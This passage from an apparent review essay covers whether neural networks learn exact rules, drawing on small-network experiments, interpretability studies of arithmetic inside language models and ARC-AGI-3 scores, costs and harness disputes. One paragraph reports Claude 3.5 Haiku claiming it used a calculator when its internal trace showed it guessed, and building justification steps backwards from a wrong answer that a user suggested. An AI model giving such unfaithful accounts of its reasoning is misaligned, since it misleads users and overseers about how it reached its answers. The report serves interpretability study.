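With shorter training, a two-layer transformer recovered the missing outcome in only 8 of 80 runs. With longer training, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on patterns it had previously failed to recover. The network predicted four steps ahead, using each prediction as input for the next, so a wrong outcome for the hidden pattern led to visible mistakes one step later, which training could correct. A rule based on five cells instead of three was easier to complete. Gray hid 8 of its 32 outcomes, which left 24 to learn from instead of seven, and all ten runs succeeded. On the same rule, networks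 that predicted only one step ahead did no better than a constant guess.

Gray's other task uses seven operations on six-bit numbers, such as XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The network has to identify from a worked example which two operations were applied in turn, then apply them to new numbers. The training data included 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. The network's accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% on the four held-out pairs that Gray examined in detail, compared with 0% to 18% for the methods based on similarity. The network's accuracy fell to between 6% and 33% when it had to answer without the intermediate steps.

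This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate. But the phrase "never seen" in the title overstates the result, because the missing pieces were present but unlabelled. The later rows of cells contained enough information to determine the hidden outcome, as Gray confirms with an equation solver, and the operation task combined parts that the network had already learned well. Recovering such pieces is still useful, because scientists also have to infer rules from their consequences.

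Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a common flaw in tests of whether networks can handle new combinations. Their networks applied sequences of functions to short strings of letters. Different sequences can have the same effect: sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the two in reverse order. A network may therefore do well on a sequence missing from its training data because it has already learned an equivalent one.

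With all such overlap removed, networks trained only on final answers scored 4% on new sequences. When every new sequence had an equivalent in the training data, they scored 70%. When the functions were random lookup tables, no two sequences were equivalent, and the score was zero even for sequences of two functions. Networks that also learned the intermediate results handled new sequences of the same length almost perfectly, but they too did worse when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions. Gray's results without intermediate steps may also be partly due to equivalence, since different bit operations often give the same result on particular numbers.

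### Building the algorithm in

An engineer who wants a network to follow a rule can supply more of the rule in advance. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, studied insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and moves it left past every larger one. They first trained a standard network on the algorithm's intermediate states as well as the final order. It learned to produce the final order but made little use of the intermediate states.

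On lists of 16 numbers, the network's internal state contained the sorted order after 4 steps for 32 of 64 test lists. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps, so the network was not following that algorithm. Its own method was not necessarily bad, since other sorting methods also need fewer steps than insertion sort. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not identify the method it used.

They then designed a tightly constrained network. Its cells form a chain, and each cell has one of six labels that mark its role in the algorithm. After every step, the network has to reduce its internal state to these labels, so it cannot carry other information forward. Trained only on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers.

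That success depended heavily on the designers. They gave the network the result of every comparison, so it did not learn to compare numbers itself. They also trained one part of it directly to recognise when a number had reached its place. Without that training signal, the network sorted none of the lists, not even those of 16. A learned rule can be exact and work at any length tested, but here people who knew the algorithm supplied most of it, and the design would need substantial changes for another task.

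### Shortcuts that get in the way later

A general learner has to build on what it has learned. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared two transformers, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of simple statements in shuffled order, such as "b is a flipped" and "c is the same as b". BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it repeats one operation like a loop in a program.

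After training on chains of four statements, both networks made no errors on the fourth statement. ALBERT could also handle a fifth and sixth, while BERT performed at chance on those. The experimenters then trained the networks on similar tasks with different kinds of flip. ALBERT learned each new task faster than the last. BERT gained less from its experience, and one of four runs failed to learn the later tasks at all.

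The attention patterns suggest why. In a small ALBERT, each statement attended mainly to the one before it, as a step-by-step solution requires. In a small BERT, the later layers concentrated on a single word in the first statement. Redman and colleagues caution that attention patterns alone do not prove that ALBERT runs a loop.

A harder test mixed flips from tasks that the networks had learned separately. Reminders of the old tasks raised ALBERT's accuracy on the fifth statement from about 35% to almost 60%, compared with 85% for training on the full mixture from the start. Gradually combining the tasks during training closed this gap for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose early shortcut had become entrenched. A shortcut can therefore make the next task harder even if it did no harm on the task that produced it. Without reminders, both networks forgot the old tasks, but mixing in 1% of the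 earlier examples largely solved that problem.

### What small networks cannot show about large ones

These experiments are useful for testing claims that something is impossible. A single network that learns exact modular addition disproves the claim that gradient descent never finds exact rules. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often large models learn such rules. Gray makes this distinction explicitly and does not claim that any particular language model recovers missing rules in practice.

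Small networks also have less capacity. Adding a second attention head removed the sorting failure, and the largest language models have thousands of heads. But more capacity does not always help. Among the sorting networks with one head per layer, wider ones were more likely to learn the single-stage solution that failed. These experiments show no simple trend that predicts how networks a billion times larger would behave.

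Experimenters can train a small network a hundred times and count how often each solution appears. The developer of a large model usually has the budget for only one full run, so no one could tell whether chance had affected which rules the model learned. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether starting weights affect which rules large models learn from natural data.

Natural data come from many overlapping rules and seldom have a single correct rule to check against. They may give a network far more indirect evidence about a missing rule than rows of cells do, but that evidence is noisier. A large model can also write out its working or run a program, as GPT-5-Thinking did on the hidden-positions task that a small network failed. Most of the failures above occurred in networks that had to answer directly or could not check their work.

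Some findings from small networks partly hold for larger ones. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict the output of real computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially on programs that did the same job as ones in the additional training data, and only slightly on the others. Replacing the programs' names with random strings did not change this, so the model had not simply matched names to answers. But the programs differed in many ways that the experimenters could not control, and nobody knows exactly what was in the model's earlier training data.

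## What trained language models do inside: the evidence from dissection

Researchers can also study the inner workings of a full-sized language model after training. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, because the answers are easy to check and researchers can compare the model's method with several known exact ones.

### How researchers trace a computation

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the internal state, for each token. Each layer updates that state in two stages. First, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Then a block of several thousand neurons, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. A neuron's activation is the strength of its response to the current input.

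Activation patching reveals which of these parts a model relies on. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it as follows:

1. Give the model one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations.
2. Give it another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replace the activation of one head, MLP or neuron with the stored value.
3. Measure how far the probability of the right answer, 158, falls and how far that of the other problem's answer, 38, rises.

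They combine the two changes into one number:

effect = ½ × [rise in P(38) / old P(38) + fall in P(158) / new P(158)]

If the patch lowers P(158) from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises P(38) from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is ½ × (4 + 3) = 3.5. A part that plays no role in the calculation has an effect of about zero.

A circuit is a set of parts that together do the task. To test whether a circuit is enough alone, the researchers fix each part outside it at that part's average activation over many problems, so those parts carry no information about the particular problem. They then measure how much of the right answer's score remains, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in the whole model).

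### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor from memory. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 999 as a single token. They gave it bare problems with two numbers and analysed only those it answered correctly.

A circuit with all the MLPs but only a few attention heads kept 96% of the right answer's score. This score measures how strongly the circuit favours the right answer on problems the whole model can already solve, not how often the circuit answers correctly. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads served all four operations and copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, where the model gives its answer. The answer first became readable there about halfway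 through the 32 layers, so the later MLPs must do most of the calculation. In those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

The researchers then looked at what made each important neuron respond. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to numbers in a certain range, to a particular digit or remainder, or to two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. A match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that fit the pattern and those that activated the neuron most.

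No single neuron has to identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Suppose that four neurons respond to the problem, with patterns of the kinds just described, and that each adds one point to every number that fits its pattern:

| Pattern | 148 | 156 | 158 | 163 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
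| 5 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The right answer scores one point more than any other, although each pattern also fits many wrong answers. The real model uses many more neurons, and they add unequal amounts. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

If the account is correct, removing the neurons for one pattern should mainly harm the problems that fit it. Removing them lowered accuracy on those problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The damage was limited partly because other patterns still favoured the right answer. Removing neurons for several patterns that fit the same problem did much more harm than removing the same number for unrelated patterns.

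With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. To explain its errors, the researchers compared 50 problems it solved with 50 it did not. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain the errors. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, because some did not respond when they should have or added too little to the right number. The difference was small, and the comparison did not include the neurons' support for wrong answers.

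Nikankin and colleagues studied how the mechanism develops in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. The heuristics built up gradually between step 23,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. At every stage, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no earlier method that the heuristics had replaced, and no sudden change like the grokking of small networks. However, even the finished model gets only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right, so it is unlikely to contain an exact algorithm.

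### Numbers as positions on circles

A competing account is based on how models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, an older language model, on sums until it got 99.7% of new ones right. They found that the model represents numbers internally with waves that repeat at regular intervals, known as Fourier features. Given 15 + 93, long waves make all numbers near 108 more likely answers, while a wave of period 2 does the same for even numbers and one of period 10 for numbers ending in 8. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the model's provisional answer was often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact.

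The short waves depended on the model's earlier training on text. A copy of the network trained only on sums developed just the long waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy when the researchers gave it number representations from a model trained on text. Training on text had therefore provided a useful inductive bias for arithmetic.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports similar representations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had extra training on sums. Each number has a position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a line that gives its rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the combined shape as a helix. For example, the number 17 sits at 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second, 7 on the third and 17 on the fourth.

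They argue that these models add by rotation, as small networks do in modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those from layer 19 on turn it into the answer.

As in the small networks, several circles help separate answers that would nearly tie on one. The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

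Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and they accept that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses together. For multiplication by 1.5 and whole-number division, a general statistical summary of the same size captured more of what the model used than the helix did.

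### A rough size and an exact last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached a related account with a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Because single neurons often have several unrelated roles, they trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the same features in the original model.

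Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The table entry for 6 and 9 also became active outside ordinary sums, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Since the model uses the same entry in such different settings, it has learned more than the answers to particular problems.

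In one case outside arithmetic, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. The model also had a shortcut that ran in parallel with this general two-step method, a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

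Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes. These cases show that particular mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### One addition mechanism for several tasks

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though the months form a circle of twelve in its state, and it could have found the answer by moving around that circle.

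The researchers showed this by patching. When they copied the part of the model's state that held the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a months question into a sum made it answer 14. Patching also traced some errors to the conversion from sum to month. The model failed on questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of these trials it had the right sum, 30 in this case, and converted it to the wrong month.

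Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle, and the outputs of each group add up to the answer's position on that circle. Removing just the two neurons for odd and even made the model more likely to give an answer that was off by one.

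Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the company behind much of this research, says that the explanation is incomplete. The researchers could change the model's answers through the circles only by making the signals many times stronger than they naturally are.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They gave the same model 1,074 questions about months, many spanning several years, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the numbers closer to their ideal positions on the circles, without showing the model any correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%.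 Most of the gain must have come from changes elsewhere in the state, so the circles are only part of what the model needs.

The training questions covered sums up to 24. Accuracy also improved substantially on sums from 25 to 36, but less beyond that. Nikankin and colleagues had suggested that better arithmetic might need fundamental changes to training and model design. Here a small amount of extra training greatly improved accuracy, though it did not produce a rule that worked for sums of every size.

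Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same heuristic neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits. However, some of the copied neurons write the answer itself, so the copying may simply have supplied a finished answer, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

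### Whether many heuristics can amount to an algorithm

The two accounts of addition overlap. A neuron that responds to even results is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but it is also part of a wave of period 2. Neurons for different ranges of results can together function as a long wave. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes single neurons, while the research on circles describes what groups of neurons represent together. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only one part of a more complex mechanism.

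Rough rules can also combine into an exact one. If a model always has the right last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5, only one number with that last digit is close enough to be the answer. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 89, which is off by 6, leads to 85, the nearest number ending in 5. The method is an algorithm if the estimate is always close enough, and a heuristic if it is only usually close enough. Goodfire compares Llama's circles to a residue number system, an established way of doing exact arithmetic with remainders, but Llama's mistakes show that its version does not always work.

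The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are more organised than the word "bag" implies, at least for addition in one layer of one model. The evidence for an organised method is much weaker for multiplication and division. Researchers have shown all of these whole-number methods working only on numbers that the model reads as single tokens, a limit shared by the small networks that add modulo 113. School addition, by contrast, works on numbers of any length. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

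### Models of a board and a street map

A heuristic that picks legal moves in a game may not keep track of the board. A model with a coherent picture of a domain should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same situation. For example, if two taxi routes end at the same junction, the model should allow the same onward routes after both.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) turns this idea into a set of tests. A model trained on random routes through a city scored 100% on a version of one test that covered only the next step, but 50% on the full version, which covers longer continuations. A model can therefore give sensible directions at every step without having a consistent map.

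The same paper compares two models trained on the board game Othello. The one trained on synthetic games passed the tests, while the one trained on championship games failed. When the experimenters replaced a model's chosen move with another legal one, the synthetic-game model still played almost perfectly, but the championship-game model failed immediately. This is probably because strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a model can predict their moves without learning a rule that covers the rest.

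A model can pass such a test using heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained to predict legal Othello moves does so with many separate rules. With enough rules to cover the board, the model can track the game accurately without a compact procedure for updating the board.

### Word statistics during training

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares models' predictions on ordinary text with simple statistics of their training data. It covers more than 1,400 saved copies of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Three heuristics explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: how common each word is, how often it follows the preceding one to four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding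 text.

Transformers and two other kinds of network went through the same phases in the same order. Early in training, their predictions mostly matched the overall frequency of words. Later, the predictions matched the statistics of word pairs, then of triples and longer sequences, and moved away from the simpler statistics. Larger models moved further from the simplest statistics.

These results are correlations, so they do not show that a model calculates its predictions from such statistics. The 98% figure is the highest, not the average. Most words in everyday sentences are fairly predictable from their neighbours, so any good predictor would agree with the statistics most of the time. The remaining variation could come partly from words that depend on reasoning, such as the answer to a sum.

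### Larger models and written reasoning

Some of the older findings hold beyond the small models they came from. Nikankin and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as their main model. A split between rough size and exact remainder appears in GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The split may take a different form in models that read numbers one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such models need a further method to combine the digits.

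Most of these experiments trace a single answer that the model gives immediately. A model that writes out its working goes through all its layers again for every token and can read what it has already written. It could do 226 − 68 column by column, using only small subtractions and a record of what it has borrowed. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so memorised rules can cover them all. A model could therefore use only heuristics within each step and still carry out an exact algorithm over many steps. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to trace how each step depends on the earlier ones.

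The steps a model writes are not a reliable substitute for such tracing. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of Anthropic's research, describes a hard problem on which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the internal trace showed that it had guessed. When the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, the model worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps to justify it.

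## Measured performance and cost on unfamiliar tasks

Nobody can yet trace every step inside a large model as it produces a long answer. It is much easier to give the model an unfamiliar task and measure its performance and cost. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and run by the ARC Prize Foundation.

### Intelligence as efficiency

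The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 alongside a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that defined general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by writing the rules into the program. The chess programs that beat Magnus Carlsen, for example, cannot learn another game. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

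This standard is far lower than Solomonoff's. People can't learn pseudorandom functions from examples, so a system could meet the standard without being able to learn them.

### The first two versions

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. The tasks require basic ideas about objects and shapes, but no language or general knowledge. People take about 30 seconds per task.

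The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped. Scores rose only when systems began to do more computation while answering, either by adjusting their weights to the task's examples or by writing out long reasoning before giving an answer.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per task. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained people solved each task. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Another company's system built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

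The designers suspect that training on similar tasks explains part of this rise. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning used ARC's number codes for colours, although the prompt did not mention them. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. The model then has much less to learn during the test.

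### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

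They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate programs combined. This test is loose, because two games with programs of 1,000 characters each would fail it only if a single program of 1,000 characters or fewer could solve both. The accepted games may therefore still have a lot in common.

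The score for a level compares the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The technical report gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring, which would allow 132%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) applies the cap after squaring, which fits the stated maximum.

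On the official leaderboard, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. A success that uses all of those actions scores 4%, and the system in the example would have to stop after 50 actions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it uses.

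A forum post, *momom2's shortform*, objects that squaring penalizes below-human performance for no good reason and makes the score informative mainly near the human level. Squaring does exaggerate some improvements. For example, a model that goes from taking five times as many actions as a human to taking twice as many rises from 4% to 25%.

The human baseline is the median result among people who finished the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's result, and that the foundation changed it in April because one lucky run could set the standard. At least two people completed each game, which is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of them. But on the 25 public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get.

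### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would have scored 6.7%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 replays and found three common failures. In the most common, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game Breakout.

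The remaining failure was beating a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while using the false theory that a click teleported its character. Like the superficial cues that small networks learn, the theory fitted everything the model had seen so far. It did no harm until the second level, where the player had to push shapes into place. Opus kept to the theory and never recovered.

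Scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

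All these figures are for private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July result for Opus 5 and adds that the model completed five public games no model had beaten before. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher November figures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, and Mowshowitz's post on Fable 5.2 gives that model's score.

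ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* details the September result. With the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

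Astra cost far more per game than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. If people complete 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each completed game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of the cost per game in Astra's 99.9% run.

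ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's price is about half a million times that. The comparison is lopsided, though, because Astra's price covers hardware, staff and profit, while the human figure covers only energy.

### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and sees between steps. ARC Prize originally allowed only a minimal harness on its official leaderboard because it held that a truly general system would not need help designed for the task. The technical report supports this with a test of a harness from Duke University, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

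OpenAI raised a different issue in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model had access to at most about 42 grids, even though some levels take people 50 actions.

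OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarises older material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize responded that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

In September the foundation began publishing results for both kinds of harness. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage.

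ARC Prize's evidence is a good reason to distrust harnesses tailored to particular games, but not OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games and work the same way on any long task. Whether general learning is practical depends on the whole system that people can run, so the higher scores are more relevant here. The standard harness measures a narrower skill: how well a model chooses what to write down when it will forget everything else.

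The format in which a model receives the game may matter as much as its memory. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when the grid was a table of numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 with a description of the shapes and the ability to run code. People needed about 10. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little.

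*ARC-AGI-3* concludes the opposite, that perception is not what limits the models, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same input once it had the right harness. But the Duke harness let the model analyse its earlier observations with code, which may have fixed the problem that Banwait describes.

### Rules or brute force

Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. In a game with sliding mechanisms, for example, it recorded their lengths, the coordinates of the controls and an ordered plan for extending one part and retracting another. ARC Prize calls this an improvised algebra and considers it more precise than earlier models' notes.

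Astra's notes are better evidence than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations of its own arithmetic. On the standard harness, Astra depends on its notes to remember what it has worked out, so a wrong rule would tend to cause wrong moves later. But nobody has traced how Astra uses the notes, and it may also rely on patterns it does not write down.

In another setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. A program that makes testable predictions about a game's next state is an explicit rule rather than a loose resemblance to other games.

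The low action counts also rule out blind trial and error in the game itself, but Astra could still have used brute force elsewhere, since its programs included search algorithms. Once a system has the rules of a game, it can test plans on its own copy without making a move. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use, so a system that examined a billion plans before each move would get the same score as one that found the right move at once.

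A high score is therefore evidence of learning from little experience, but not of learning with little computation. The score alone would not rule out what Achille and Soatto call a savant, a system that uses search in place of insight. The price is a separate check, because a few hundred dollars could not pay for a search through anywhere near 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of general intelligence

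OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as saturating ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not call the model artificial general intelligence, and had warned at launch that saturating the test would not prove a model was. The test's games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and a definite way to win, all of which many real tasks lack.

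Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra gives an example of the difference. He judges that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, but the model he reviewed can infer the goal of every private game in the test.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The designers anticipated this in the technical report and deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. This reduces the problem, but practice on thousands of other puzzle games could still help. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, an article in The Decoder, reports that independent tests of Opus 5 suggested narrower gains than its ARC-AGI-3 score did, and gives targeted training as a plausible cause. No comparable test of Astra shows how much of its result came from such practice.

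The results do refute some narrower claims. In April, the technical report argued that AI models' reasoning was tied to the subjects they had learned about, and that the models were still far from adapting highly efficiently. Less than five months later, Astra learned new games in fewer actions than most people needed. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Alberto estimates that the next version of the test will come out in early 2027 at the earliest.

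### The falling price of a given score

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of playing ARC-AGI-3 at Astra's level fell at that rate, a game that cost $342 in September 2026 would cost about $26 a year later and $2 a year after that.

Some prices fall faster. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper companion to GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol scored 57 on an index that combines many benchmarks, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 a task instead of $6.24, according to マイナビニュース's Japanese news report *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The price of that score had fallen by a factor of six in under three months.

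Such falls can't come mainly from searching faster. A factor of 13 is less than four doublings, and each doubling lets a Levin search find a program only one bit longer in the same time. Better training and more efficient models must account for much of the improvement on hard tasks.

These estimates also describe scores that a system has already reached. The first system to reach a new score may be very expensive, and the highest scores still cost much more than slightly lower ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the same index, five points more than Sol, at about four times the price.

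### More computation at answering time

A model can spend more computation on an answer by writing longer reasoning or by making several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a verifier can recognise a right answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

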